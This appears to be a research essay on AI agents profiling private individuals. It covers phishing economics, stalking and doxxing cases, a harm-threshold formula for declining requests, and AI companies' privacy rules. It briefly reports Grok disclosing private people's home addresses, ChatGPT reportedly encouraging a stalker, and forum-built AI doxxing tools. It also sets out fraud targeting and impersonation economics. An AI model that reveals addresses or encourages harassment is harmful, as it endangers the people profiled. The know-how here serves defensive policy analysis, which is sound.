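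In a separate test, 70 people rated how suspicious a sample of emails seemed, from 1 to 5. The AI's emails scored 2.75, lower than both real phishing emails (4.44) and ordinary business emails (3.11). But the raters weren't the emails' targets, so they could miss false personal details that a target would notice. For example, a stranger would find an invitation based on the recipient's love of jazz nicely personal, without knowing that the recipient has never been to a jazz concert. The test shows that the emails sounded natural, but it is much weaker evidence that they would deceive their targets.

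Heiding and colleagues' experiment is at best weak evidence that depth adds little. Their experts wrote an email that suited a wide range of university researchers, while the program used each target's own projects, interests and contacts, and 54% of recipients clicked in both groups. The tie may be partly an accident, because a formatting error changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those clicked. Among the other 13 recipients, about 5 clicked, or 38%. These numbers are too small to show whether the deeper profiles helped.

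Together, the studies suggest that a few correct facts provide most of the benefit in a single email. A fraudster rarely needs Marta's race times if he knows her ward and the name of a colleague. A detailed profile may help more in a long conversation, where the victim can ask questions, but none of these experiments tested that. Such a profile could also help a fraudster decide whom to target.

### When research pays for itself

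A fraudster breaks even on research when his chance of success equals the cost of the research divided by the gain from a successful fraud. With the illustrative gain of $1,000, hiring an investigator for $284 is profitable only if the fraud succeeds more than 28.4% of the time. An agent that finds the same amount of information for $16 lowers the break-even rate to 1.6%, so the fraudster can fail with 61 people out of 62 and still cover the cost of the research.

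The exact gain affects the percentages but not the conclusion. The next table also shows the result for a gain of $136, the industry estimate that Heiding and colleagues use for the proceeds of a successful phishing attack.

| Research | Cost per person | Break-even if the gain is $1,000 | Break-even if the gain is $136 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional investigator | $284 | 28.4% | Impossible |
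| Agent with a larger budget | $70 | 7% | 51% |
| Agent that matches the investigators | $16 | 1.6% | 12% |
| Ten-minute automated profile | $3 | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Details for one personalised email | $0.03 | 0.003% | 0.02% |

Few frauds against strangers are likely to succeed 28% of the time, so paying an investigator made sense only for unusually rich or vulnerable victims. A fraud that works on one person in 50 would lose $264 per target with an investigator but make $4 with the agent, so cheaper research makes ordinary people worth targeting.

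Besides doing the research, the fraudster has to contact people, talk to some of them, move the money and avoid arrest. If these other steps cost $200 per target and the gain is $1,000, cheaper research lowers the break-even rate only from 48.4% to 21.6%. Cheap research is most useful when the other steps are cheap too, as they are for bulk email. Agents may also make those steps cheaper, for example by carrying on the conversations.

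It is harder to say whether real frauds reach the break-even rate, because Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a payment. They instead used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, where 0.6% to 7.9% of clicks lead to a sale, depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. These rates are little better than guesses for fraud, since a person who follows a link to a shop may want to buy something, while a person who follows a fraudulent link may become suspicious.

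If 10.4% of people click and 2.35% of those lose money, the fraud succeeds 0.24% of the time. When each success gains $1,000, the expected gain is about $2.40 per target, which easily covers a profile that costs three cents but not one that costs $3 or $16. For bulk email, it therefore makes more economic sense to build a shallow profile of every target than to profile any of them in depth.

The formula for uplift gives a similar answer. In the German experiment, personalisation raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points over a generic email. With a conversion rate of 2.35% and a gain of $136, those extra clicks are worth about 14 cents per email. Personalisation costs three cents, so the uplift is 11 cents per person, or roughly $1,100 for 10,000 people. At the lowest conversion rate the uplift is less than a cent, and at the highest it is about 45 cents.

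A fraudster also has to recover the cost of building the program, which is spread across all his victims. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building it takes 260 hours of skilled work, or about $16,000. They calculate that a fraudster in a country with average global wages would have to target 2,832 people to break even at the highest conversion rate, and 45,860 at the lowest. These estimates use the 54% click rate, so the number of targets needed could be much higher. But AI now writes much of the software that people once wrote by hand, so the $16,000 estimate is probably too high.

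These calculations treat every target alike. Heiding and colleagues assume that a fraudster can't observe people's income or gullibility before choosing whom to target, but a profile might reveal both.

Suppose one person in 50 has $5,000 that a fraudster has a 10% chance of getting, the others have nothing he can take, and each attempt costs $100. Attacking all 50 costs $5,000 and brings in $500 on average. If a $3 profile of each person identifies the right one, he spends $150 on profiles and $100 on a single attempt, for an average profit of $250. The profiles make the fraud profitable without making any message more persuasive. Experiments that send an email to everyone on a list can't measure this benefit.

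### Filters and other obstacles

In the German experiment, the university exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter so that the training emails would arrive. This probably didn't inflate the results, because the university's commercial filter flagged just 1 of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it on them. A real fraudster would still face other obstacles, because email providers also block senders and domains that others have reported.

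Better filters are possible. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to rate how suspicious 381 emails were. It recognised about 97% of the phishing emails, including all those written by AI, and wrongly flagged none of the legitimate ones. The test included only 18 legitimate emails, though, so a model with a false alarm rate as high as 15% could still have flagged none of them. Most people would soon turn off a filter that hid one real email in seven. Screening 1,000 emails cost between $3 and $9, depending on the model, so the price is unlikely to stop anyone from using such a filter.

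Other safeguards work after the victim clicks. A stolen password may be useless if the account also requires a code from the owner's phone, and a bank may hold a suspicious payment. If these measures stop the same share of tailored and generic attacks, personalisation still multiplies losses by the same factor but adds fewer victims.

Filters do little for Marta if the fraudster telephones her, or if he writes to her sister through a messaging app.

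### Posing as someone the victim knows

The experiments mostly tested emails about work. The German researchers invented all their senders, and Francia and colleagues used no emails written as if from the participant's coworker. The results therefore provide little evidence about frauds that depend on impersonating someone the victim loves or trusts. Facts disclosed by others are likely to be most useful in those frauds.

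Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an experiment, published by Tom Jagatic and colleagues in 2007, in which context from social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. Jagatic's team sent Indiana University students emails that appeared to come from either a friend or a stranger at the university. The students were young, and nearly two decades of warnings may have made people more careful. Still, knowing who someone's friends were made far more difference than anything the German researchers' program found on the web.

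A fraudster who wants to pose as a relative needs to know who the relatives are, what they call one another and what is happening in their lives. Any member of the family can reveal these facts, as Marta's sister does with her birthday photographs.

A fraudster can also use a profile to steal from someone other than the person it describes. He might pose as Marta and ask her sister for an urgent loan, using details of Marta's job and habits to make the story believable. The sister's own posts may have made the fraud possible. An estimate of uplift that counted only what he could take from Marta would leave out her sister's loss.

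It is still unclear how much a detailed profile would add to such a fraud. A frightened parent may pay after hearing only a familiar name and a plausible emergency. A cautious parent would ask a question that only their child should be able to answer, and a fraudster with a 25-page dossier might well know the answer. A detailed profile therefore seems most likely to help against people who try to check the caller's identity. That is worrying because security training tells people to check, although calling the relative on a known number would work however much the fraudster knew.

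### Evidence from real fraud

If cheap profiles are so useful, we would expect fraudsters to be using them. Heiding and colleagues summarized their experiment in *Human study on AI spear phishing campaigns*, a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter was confused that they had not heard of scammers fully exploiting the technique, and the researchers replied that it was "just a matter of time".

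Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues provide some evidence about what criminals send. They used language models to classify 6,000 emails reported since September 2023 to a database run by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The models labelled 3,937 as spear phishing, but found personalisation, such as the recipient's name, an interest or a recent activity, in only 8.6% of those. The share was between 75% and 92% in the emails that the researchers' own models wrote.

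There are several possible reasons. Generic phishing costs almost nothing and still catches some people, so criminals who make a living from it have little need to change. The database may also undercount personalised emails, because people are less likely to report a message they find convincing. And the sample goes back to 2023, when agents were far worse at research.

Other statistics suggest that targeted attacks do disproportionate damage. Czybik and colleagues cite the security company Barracuda Networks, which found that spear phishing made up 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells protection against such attacks, and its figures concern organisations. Criminals also put the most care into attacking valuable targets, so the emails may do more damage partly because of who receives them.

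According to FBI complaint data cited by Francia and colleagues, the highest median losses come from business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically poses as an executive or a supplier to obtain a payment. The fraudster needs to know who works with whom, which fits the idea that facts about relationships are especially valuable. But the losses don't show how fraudsters learned those facts, and some found them in a hacked mailbox.

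Heiding and colleagues also cite FBI figures showing that phishing incidents rose by more than 200% between 2019 and 2023. Since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, AI can't explain most of that rise. Francia and colleagues conclude that industry reports count phishing in too many different ways to show whether attacks are becoming more targeted. Police forces and banks could help answer that question by asking victims what the fraudster knew about them and checking whether a relative, an employer or a club had published it.

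## When the expected harm is enough to decline a request

Besides fraudsters who want Marta's money, an agent could help people who want to find, frighten or hurt her. Most users who ask about her will intend none of this, so an agent that refused every request would fail many honest people. But if it never refused, it would eventually help someone dangerous. The harm threshold is the level of expected harm above which an agent should decline or limit its help, and a short calculation gives a rough estimate of it.

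### Working out the threshold

Imagine that a large number of people type the same request. A share *q* of them have a harmful purpose, and the remaining 1 − *q* are honest. The calculation needs four more quantities:

- *B* is the benefit to an honest requester.
- *H* is the harm to the subject if a harmful requester succeeds.
- *u* is the chance of that harm that the agent's help adds. Like targeting uplift, it leaves out whatever the requester could have done anyway.
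- *c* is the intrusion on the subject, which occurs whatever the requester's purpose.

The average request brings a benefit of (1 − *q*)*B*, because only honest requesters' benefits count. It causes an expected harm of *quH*, and it costs the subject *c* every time. Helping is therefore worthwhile only if

(1 − *q*)*B* − *quH* − *c* > 0

Collecting the terms that contain *q* gives

*q* < (*B* − *c*) / (*B* + *uH*)

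Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose *B* is 1, *H* is 1,000 for a violent attack, and the agent's help raises the chance of an attack by five percentage points, so *u* is 0.05. If *c* is zero, the limit is 1/51, or about 2%. If *c* is 0.5, it is 0.5/51, or about 1%. The limit is so low because the expected harm from one harmful request equals the benefit from 50 honest ones.

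Other requests about the same woman have very different limits. In these examples, *H* is always 1,000.

| Request | *B* | *u* | *c* | Help only if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Marta holds a nursing licence | 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 50% |
| Her full profile, ignoring the intrusion | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 2% |
| Her full profile, counting the intrusion | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Her full profile, for users with a pressing need | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 16% |
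| Her full profile, for idle curiosity | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 | No limit is low enough |

### Intrusion without any harmful purpose

Interdependent privacy affects the calculation through *c*. Marta published nothing, gains nothing from the profile and doesn't know about it, so her loss is an externality, like the one her sister causes by posting a photograph.

A profile of Marta also intrudes on her sister and her former partner, because it describes them too. If *c* is 0.5 for Marta, 0.2 for the former partner and 0.1 for the sister, the total is 0.8 and the limit drops to about 0.4%. If the total reaches *B*, the limit is zero, because the profile would harm the people it describes at least as much as it helped its readers, even if every user were honest.

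The profile could harm Marta even if she never learns that it exists. Most people would mind a lodger reading their diary even if he put it back where he found it, and a rule that ignored undetected intrusions would favour whoever hid them best. In the comments that Chen and colleagues analysed, people described feeling violated and helpless. They could neither stop strangers from reading public pages nor easily persuade publishers to delete them. The comments are some evidence that *c* is above zero, though not of its size. For a single lookup, such as a licence check, it is probably close to zero.

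### Evidence on stalking and doxxing

An estimated 3.4 million people aged 16 and over in the United States (1.3%) were stalked in 2019, according to the Department of Justice's *Office on Violence Against Women's Grant Funds Used to Address Stalking* (2022). Most (67%) knew their stalker. A current or former partner was responsible in 25% of cases and a stranger in 18%.

Much of this stalking depends on knowing where someone is. Of the 2.3 million victims of "traditional" stalking, which excludes phone calls and online behaviour, 58% said the stalker had followed or watched them, and 31% said the stalker had waited for them at home, work, school or elsewhere. About 42% said the stalker had pestered their friends or family to find out where the victim was.

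The last of these figures is directly relevant to agents. If a stalker calls Marta's sister, she can refuse to answer and warn Marta, but if he has an agent read the sister's posts, neither woman learns that anyone was asking about Marta.

Surveys elsewhere give higher rates, perhaps partly because they define stalking differently. Home Office minister Jess Phillips (2026) told Parliament that 3.5% of people aged 16 to 59 in England and Wales had experienced stalking in the year to March 2025. She added that the trend had been fairly flat for a decade. AI had therefore not visibly raised the total by then, although today's agents came later. The Victims' Commissioner's *From risk to harm* reports that stalking is a powerful predictor of serious harm, including homicide, so a large value of *H* is reasonable.

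The murder of Amy Boyer shows how purchased information can contribute to a killing. Justice Dalianis (2003) set out the facts for the New Hampshire Supreme Court in *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch*. In July 1999, Liam Youens began ordering information about Boyer from Docusearch, an online investigation service. Over six weeks he paid $20 for a search for her date of birth, $45 for her Social Security number, $30 for her home address and $109 for her workplace. A subcontractor found out where Boyer worked by phoning her and pretending to be someone else. Five weeks later, Youens drove to the workplace, shot Boyer dead as she left and then killed himself.

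Youens had already given Docusearch a home address for Boyer, so selling it back to him probably added little to the danger. Her workplace address was new to him, and he killed her there. He might have followed her from home without it, so no one can say how much that sale raised the risk, but *u* was clearly larger for the workplace address than for the home address.

Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots* that abusers have used people-search sites for decades. These sites sell addresses for a few dollars or less, rarely with any serious check on the buyer. Chatbots can now find addresses too. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré described a test that gave Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, usually with only the word "address" added. Grok gave correct current home addresses for ten of them and accurate work addresses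 for another four. It often added unrequested phone numbers and lists of relatives, including several of one person's children. In about a dozen cases it gave addresses for someone else, which could send a stalker to a stranger's door. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests.

Doxxing means deliberately sharing someone's personal information to harass or endanger them, and it often uses publicly available facts (Electronic Frontier Foundation, *Doxxing Safety Part II*, 2026). Some harassers have built agents for it. Users of Soyjak.party, a forum known for harassment campaigns, have developed several AI doxxing tools since October 2025, according to Open Measures' *In 2026, New Threats Are Emerging on 6 Platforms*. They mostly target private individuals, and they have combined old fragments from data breaches, such as birthdays and the names of family members, to identify and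 attack new targets.

Antipov adds that the creator of one tool, which appeared in March 2026, told a language model to play a private detective and advertised the tool as fully autonomous. Forum users warned that the models could mix people up. Open Measures found mentions of the tools on two other platforms, and finished reports on at least four private people. That is a small number, but the people who ordered the reports belonged to a community that exists partly to harass others, so *q* in that group was close to 100%.

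Two recent criminal cases also involved chatbots. Brett Dadig pleaded guilty in March 2026 to stalking and threatening 11 women in 2025. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1506* (2026), charging documents reportedly described ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend" and said it encouraged him. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that Darren Zhou, a Florida man, told ChatGPT about his former girlfriend's hobbies and the places she often went, and soon began writing about raping and killing her. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies and received eight years' probation.

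Neither account describes ChatGPT finding information about a victim. Zhou had dated the woman for six months and already knew where she spent her time, so a profile might have added little. A specialist at the Suzy Lamplugh Trust, a charity that runs Britain's National Stalking Helpline, offers better evidence about searching. She reports in London Metropolitan University's *AI and smart devices creating new stalking dangers authorities can't handle* that stalkers increasingly use AI tools to gather information, though this is a practitioner's impression without numbers. The cases show that people with harmful purposes do ask AI systems about their victims, but not how often the answers make an attack possible.

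### What raises or lowers the limit

A home address or a live location usually increases *u* and *H* more than any other fact. A live location gives the subject no time to react, and a home address stays useful for years. Marta's shift pattern carries some of both risks because it lets a stranger predict where she will be on a given night.

The danger also depends little on whether a fact is secret. In the Boyer case, the New Hampshire court ruled that where someone works isn't private if the public can readily observe it, so finding it out couldn't count as an intrusion. But it also ruled that an investigator must take reasonable care before disclosing such information to a client.

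How much an agent adds to the risk depends on the subject's situation. If a people-search site already sells a man's address for a dollar, an agent that finds it gives a stalker little extra help. A woman who has moved to escape somebody may have kept her new address off all those sites, but a cousin's photograph could still reveal it. In her case, *u* could be many times the average. An agent that judged the risk by the typical subject would therefore underestimate it for the people in most danger, and the agent usually can't tell who they are.

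Information about health and relationships mainly affects *c*. Knowing that Marta was treated for depression doesn't help anyone find her, but she may have told only two people about it. Such facts can still lead to serious harm, for example if a user blackmails her or tells a violent relative about a new partner. After the breakup, Zhou repeatedly questioned his former girlfriend about a man who had commented on one of her TikTok videos. A complete list of her friends would have given him more people to be jealous of.

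An agent should decline requests about children at a lower level of expected harm than requests about adults. Children can't meaningfully agree to what parents, schools and clubs publish about them, and they will live with the consequences longest. Few strangers have a good reason to profile a child, so a larger share of these requests is probably harmful. A father who wants to know what the web reveals about his own daughter has a good reason, but an agent may not be able to confirm that he is her father.

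A public role lowers *c* and raises *B*, but only for facts connected with the role. Voters benefit from knowing how a school official spent public money, and the official should expect them to ask. They gain almost nothing from knowing where she lives, and her position may make that fact more dangerous. GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, reports that militants now target individual election workers, journalists and school officials. The militants publish their targets' home addresses, workplaces and family photographs to intimidate them or to inspire others to attack. The relatives in those photographs usually have no public role.

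As a profile broadens, the intrusion and the danger tend to grow faster than the benefit. If a clinic is considering Marta for a job, her race results and old relationships would add little to *B*, but they would add to *c* and could help somebody find her.

The same happens when a request covers many people. Suppose a list of ten people is worth 1 to the user and harms each person listed by 0.1 through the intrusion alone. The total intrusion is 1, which cancels the benefit, so the request can't be justified however small the share of harmful users. 404 Media's *‘Dogequest’ Site Claims to Dox Tesla Owners Across the U.S* describes a website that mapped what it claimed were the names, addresses and phone numbers of Tesla owners, and offered to remove anyone who proved they had sold the car. It is hard to think of an honest purpose that would require such a map.

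*H* should be larger for harm that can't be undone, as when Grok revealed the legal name of the performer in CyberScoop's report. A mistaken refusal is usually easier to fix, since the user can explain more or look elsewhere. But someone who needs to know tonight whether a violent man has left prison may not have time to look elsewhere.

### Identical requests with different purposes

The hardest requests are those that honest and dangerous users would word the same way. Suppose a user writes, "My ex was violent and I need to know where they live now." The user might be a woman who fears that the man who attacked her has moved nearby. But the user could also be her attacker, who wants to find her after she moved away and has every reason to describe himself as the victim.

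The woman's benefit could be very large. If *B* is 20 and *c* is 0.5, the limit rises to 28%. But *q* is probably also much higher here than among people who ask about nurses or old classmates. A person who needs an agent to find a former partner's address has often lost contact because the former partner did not want to be found.

The two users differ most in how much a narrower answer would help them. The woman may have most of what she needs if she learns that the man is still in prison or lives in another part of the country. The man would gain much less from the same search about her, because she has no prison record and he needs her exact address. It is therefore best to decline to give an address but share the man's prison status, for which the expected harm is well below the threshold for declining. The risk of naming a region falls in between, since even the name of a town could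 help him find her if she has fled.

Refusing is not entirely fair to the woman, because she sometimes really needs the address. Telling her to ask the police doesn't fully solve this. Only 29% of stalking victims in the Department of Justice survey had reported the stalking, and a third of those who had not thought the police could do nothing. A refusal therefore hurts her more than it would if she could rely on their help. Refusing is still the less dangerous mistake, because she may find help elsewhere, while a woman whose attacker has found her may not survive long enough to move again.

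"Tell me everything about James Okafor, who teaches at the grammar school" might come from someone preparing for a first date with James, or from someone he turned down last year who is now obsessed with him. The person going on the date wants to know whether he is who he claims to be and whether he has been convicted of violence. Looking up those facts would benefit that person greatly and would be of little use to the person obsessed with him. James's address, weekly routine and the names of his former girlfriends would help the obsessed person a lot but wouldn't make the date much safer.

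The rest of the conversation can also change the estimate of *q*. Suppose 1% of people who make this request are obsessed, and they are 50 times as likely as the others to mention that James has blocked their number. Once a user mentions it, the chance that the user is obsessed rises from 1% to about 34%, far above every limit in the earlier table except the one for a licence check.

A reassuring explanation is much weaker evidence. If 90% of honest users and 80% of obsessed ones say they are going on a date, that explanation lowers the chance that a user is obsessed only from 1% to 0.9%. Dangerous users can easily repeat a good reason, but they have no motive to invent a bad one. An agent should therefore give much more weight to signs of a harmful purpose than to claims of a good one. Zhou's messages included threats that few honest users would write, but a calmer man with the same purpose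 might have asked only about her favourite café.

In the last pair, a user gives the agent a pseudonymous account and asks, "Find out who runs this and where she works." A reporter might send this request while investigating the sale of fake cancer cures, and a harasser might send it because he dislikes the woman's opinions. Anyone can claim to be a reporter. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) includes examples in which users asked about doxxing or tracking someone and said they were writing an article or making a documentary. The model refused to supply the method and explained the risks.

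An agent can rarely check a user's profession, but it can often check what the subject has done. Identifying the owner of an account that openly sells fake cures benefits the public whoever asks, but there is no such benefit if the account only posts opinions about films, even if the user has a press card. The reporters who requested Charles Medico's criminal record could cite a crime commission's public description of his family's company.

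Evidence of wrongdoing doesn't make every fact about a person fair to reveal. Harassers also pursue people who have done something wrong, and some are more dangerous because they believe their target deserves it. The reporter needs the seller's name and probably her business address, but where her children go to school would add nothing to the story.

### When nobody knows how many users are harmful

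One objection is that nobody knows *q*. Users don't declare harmful purposes, and a company that studied its own records would identify only the users who inadvertently revealed theirs.

The stalking figures allow a rough estimate of the share of requests that are harmful. At the American rate, 13 out of 1,000 people are stalked in a year. Suppose each victim has one stalker, who asks an agent for a full profile ten times, and each of the 1,000 people is also the subject of five honest requests. Then 130 of the 5,130 requests, or 2.5%, are harmful. With only one honest request per person, the share would be 11.5%. With five honest requests per person and one request per stalker, it would be about 0.3%. These assumptions are all plausible, and they give answers on both sides of the 1% to 2% limit.

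The objection therefore holds for full profiles of private individuals, but it matters much less for other requests. The illustrative limit for a licence check is 50%, well above any of these estimates. For a profile that satisfies only idle curiosity, no value of *q* is low enough to justify it. An agent can often decide without knowing the share of harmful users. When it can't, narrowing the question may make the request safer.

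Not knowing the user's purpose is also a poor reason to go ahead. The Boyer case contains no evidence that Docusearch knew why Youens wanted the information. According to its records, one call to him lasted less than a minute. Dalianis noted that private citizens generally have no duty to protect others from criminals, because it would be unfair to hold them responsible for crimes they couldn't anticipate. But the court found that stalking is a foreseeable risk of selling personal information, so investigators owe the subject reasonable care. It said this is "especially true" when they don't know the client or the purpose. The ruling applies only in New Hampshire and concerns businesses that sell information, but its reasoning fits an agent that knows nothing about its user.

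Uncertainty about *u* may be an even bigger problem. If the agent's help raised the chance of an attack by half a percentage point instead of five, the limit for a full profile with *c* at 0.5 would rise from 1% to about 8%. Nobody has measured this experimentally for physical violence, and nobody could do so ethically. Jackson and colleagues, writing about cyber attacks, argue that thresholds should be quantitative even when the numbers are uncertain, because otherwise developers can't tell when they are approaching one. Stating the numbers also lets someone who disagrees identify which one is wrong. The formula is more reliable for ranking requests than for setting the exact percentage at which an agent should refuse.

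### Whether benefits can outweigh a person's rights

Some people will object to the calculation even if every number in it is correct. Suppose 2,000 people request a profile and 1% of them are harmful. Ignoring *c*, the 1,980 honest users gain 1 each, for a total of 1,980. The other 20 each have an extra 5% chance of carrying out an attack, so the agent's help leads to one attack on average, which counts as 1,000. The formula favours helping, even though one woman suffers a violent attack and gets nothing in return so that 1,980 people can have a small convenience.

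Choosing a larger *H* doesn't fully answer this serious objection, because with enough users and a small enough *q*, minor benefits can still add up to more than any finite harm. If people have a right not to be put in danger for the convenience of strangers, it shouldn't matter how many strangers benefit.

Applied strictly, though, the same principle would rule out telephone directories and perhaps cars, since both expose some people to serious harm for the convenience of many others. Most people accept small risks of this kind when the activity is useful enough and those responsible take reasonable care. They are less willing to do so when the victim deliberately stayed out of sight.

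A better way to respect rights is to set some fixed limits before calculating anything. For example, an agent could refuse to give private individuals' home addresses to strangers, however many users would find them convenient, and use the formula only for the remaining requests. But under that rule, the agent would also refuse a woman who needs to know whether the man who attacked her has moved to the next street. Her safety is also at stake, so an agent can't avoid comparing harms and benefits by giving rights priority over benefits.

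## Refusal policies and their alternatives

AI companies can't weigh every request about a private person individually, so they train their models to follow general rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to reveal private or sensitive facts about a person, "even if the information is available somewhere online". This wording rules out the argument that published information is free to use.

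### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority and gives the privacy rule the highest rank, called "root". A business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can't switch the rule off, and a user can't override it by giving a good reason. Context still helps determine what counts as private.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give her office's contact details rather than refuse on the grounds that public figures have privacy too. When the user explains that they meant her personal mobile number, the model should decline to give it and offer the office's details instead.

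In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who wants to propose a business partnership to a company called Acme asks for a list of all its employees, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. The model should withhold the private details and suggest another way to approach the company. OpenAI marks a flat refusal as wrong, presumably because the user has a legitimate aim that doesn't require the list. It also marks an answer as wrong if the model starts collecting names, guessing email addresses and looking up where people live.

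These examples fit contextual integrity fairly well. A model may share the mayor's office phone number but not her personal mobile number. OpenAI also lets its models list estate agents in a Texas city with their contact details, which the agents want clients to find.

None of the examples involves a request for everything about a private individual. The rule would surely cover Marta's home address and her treatment for depression. It is less clear whether it covers her race times, her ward and her sister's name, which are hardly sensitive on their own. The rule restricts certain kinds of information, but much of the danger to Marta comes from combining details.

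OpenAI's ranking also affects the woman who wants to know where her violent former partner lives. She probably wouldn't get the address. Another root rule requires models to try to prevent imminent harm, which might favour telling her, but models should default to inaction when two root rules conflict.

The wording of these rules dates from 27 October 2025. OpenAI has said it won't announce every update. *OpenAI Model Spec* (2026), a blog post by the voice-agent vendor CallSphere, describes a revision of 18 December 2025 that tightened protections for teenagers, responses on safety-critical subjects and limits on developers. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) still called the Spec its formal framework for how models should behave.

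Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on judgement. Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to be exceptionally helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions, and compares it to a person who has good values and is extremely good at their job. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* gives an example. If a user asks which household chemicals could combine to make a dangerous gas, Claude should assume that they want to stay safe, and answer. It should be more hesitant if they ask for instructions for making the gas at home.

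By analogy, Claude should be more willing to explain what race results can reveal about runners in general than to work out where one runner lives. Paying attention to how a request is worded helps less when an abused woman and her abuser would type the same sentence.

Neither document fully predicts what a model will do. According to ITPro, Anthropic gives Claude extra instructions on some sensitive subjects, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

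### Six policies for the request about Marta

A developer could choose among at least six policies. The table shows how an agent following each policy would respond to four parties who might ask about Marta: a clinic considering hiring her, an old school friend who wants to invite her to a reunion, a former patient who has become fixated on her, and Marta herself.

| Policy | Clinic | School friend | Fixated patient | Marta |
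|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all requests about private individuals | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Refuse listed types of information | Licence status | Her workplace | Her ward and race dates, but no address | All but the listed types |
| Answer single questions, compile no profile | Licence status | Her workplace | An answer to his question | Single answers, no overview |
| Decide by stated purpose | Licence status | Her workplace | Everything, if he lies well | Everything |
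| Require the subject's consent | Licence status, if she agrees | A reply, if she wants to send one | Nothing | Everything, if she proves who she is |
| Help, with volume limits and account review | Whatever it asks for | Whatever he asks for | Everything, unless a reviewer notices | Everything |

A blanket refusal is the only policy in the table that needs no judgement about the user, but the agent still has to decide who counts as a private individual. The policy also blocks the licence check, even though the check protects the clinic's patients and hardly affects Marta's privacy.

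The blanket rule also stops people from finding out how exposed they are. Chen and colleagues audited 30 volunteers of different ages and occupations with IcebergExplorer, their profiling program. Three quarters of them found information that someone had published without their consent, and 80% supported the audit. The public doesn't seem to want a blanket rule either. When the researchers asked 60 people whether investigating public information invades privacy, the answers ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion".

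Refusing listed types of information, such as home addresses and medical records, is closest to OpenAI's approach. Developers can test such a rule, and users can predict what it will block. But it applies to each fact separately, so it can miss facts that are revealing only in combination. A bakery sign, a hospital's rota and the date of a race together showed when Marta's flat would be empty, and no sensible list would include any of them. A longer list would catch more combinations, but would also block many harmless answers.

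An agent can answer single questions about a person but refuse to compile a profile. This avoids much of the problem, because the agent never puts the person's work schedule and address in the same document. But one answer can be enough to endanger someone in hiding. The policy also frustrates people with a good reason to ask several questions, such as a woman checking on a man before a first date. And it works only if the agent treats a series of questions about one person as a single request.

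Even for a lookup, the agent may have to read a lot about someone to make sure it has found the right Marta. Under this policy, it should use those details to confirm the match and leave them out of the answer.

Requiring consent lets the person with the most to lose decide, but it also gives a veto to people who shouldn't have one. A woman who wants to know whether her attacker has left prison would need his permission, and asking for it would tell him that she was looking. A reporter would need permission from the seller of fake cancer cures. Marta's profile also describes her sister and her former partner, so her consent alone wouldn't cover everyone in it.

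Consent is simplest when the user is the subject, but anyone who wants a profile of Marta can claim to be her. OpenAI's rule on political persuasion addresses a similar problem. A user who asks a model to persuade him to change his vote should get only general arguments, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. A provider could verify Marta's identity before showing her a profile, but it would then have to collect more information about her.

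The last policy relies on what the provider can observe across many requests. Suppose an account costs $20 a month and is limited to profiling four people a day, or 120 a month. Each profile costs a fraudster about 17 cents. In the earlier estimate, the extra clicks from personalising a phishing email were worth about 14 cents, so the limit would make the fraud unprofitable. Profiling 10,000 people in a month would also take 84 accounts, which a provider might notice. The limit wouldn't affect the fixated patient, because he wants only one profile.

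Account review might catch him, as it caught Darren Zhou, whom OpenAI reported to the FBI. But reviewers can act only on what a user reveals, and they may read the messages after the agent has answered.

Review also intrudes on users, including the people it is meant to protect. A woman may describe her partner's violence to an agent because she isn't ready to tell anyone else. If she knows that staff could read the conversation and pass it to the police, she may say nothing. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026), an analysis of American AI companies' policies on such referrals, names this effect as a question for future research. It also cautions that companies' internal practices may differ from their published policies.

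These policies fail in different cases, so a developer can combine them. An agent could refuse to give strangers a private individual's home address or live location, answer specific questions about most other things, and compile full profiles only of people who ask about themselves or whose public role justifies it. Volume limits would deal with bulk use. The clinic would then get its answer, and the patient wouldn't get an address, though he might still learn which ward Marta works on. The woman who needs her attacker's address would still have to get it elsewhere.

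The agent can help the school friend write an invitation and suggest asking the running club to pass it on to Marta. He can then contact her without being told anything about her, such as where she lives or works, and she decides whether to reply. A stalker could misuse this too, but an unwanted letter through the club is much less dangerous than a visit to her flat.

### Asking users why they want to know

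In OpenAI's mayor example, the model declines to give out the mayor's mobile number but makes a similar offer, asking the user to "let me know the purpose of your contact" so that it can suggest an official channel. Elsewhere, OpenAI tells its models never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

The two instructions can be reconciled because the model asks about the purpose after it has refused to give the mobile number, and no answer will change that refusal. The answer only helps it decide whether to suggest, say, the press office or the department that repairs the roads.

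The ban on asking comes from a rule about illegal activity. The model should take a harmful purpose into account if the user volunteers it, but should not ask about it. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and the model should do the arithmetic without asking whether the user plans to build it. If the user says they do, the model should refuse the same calculation.

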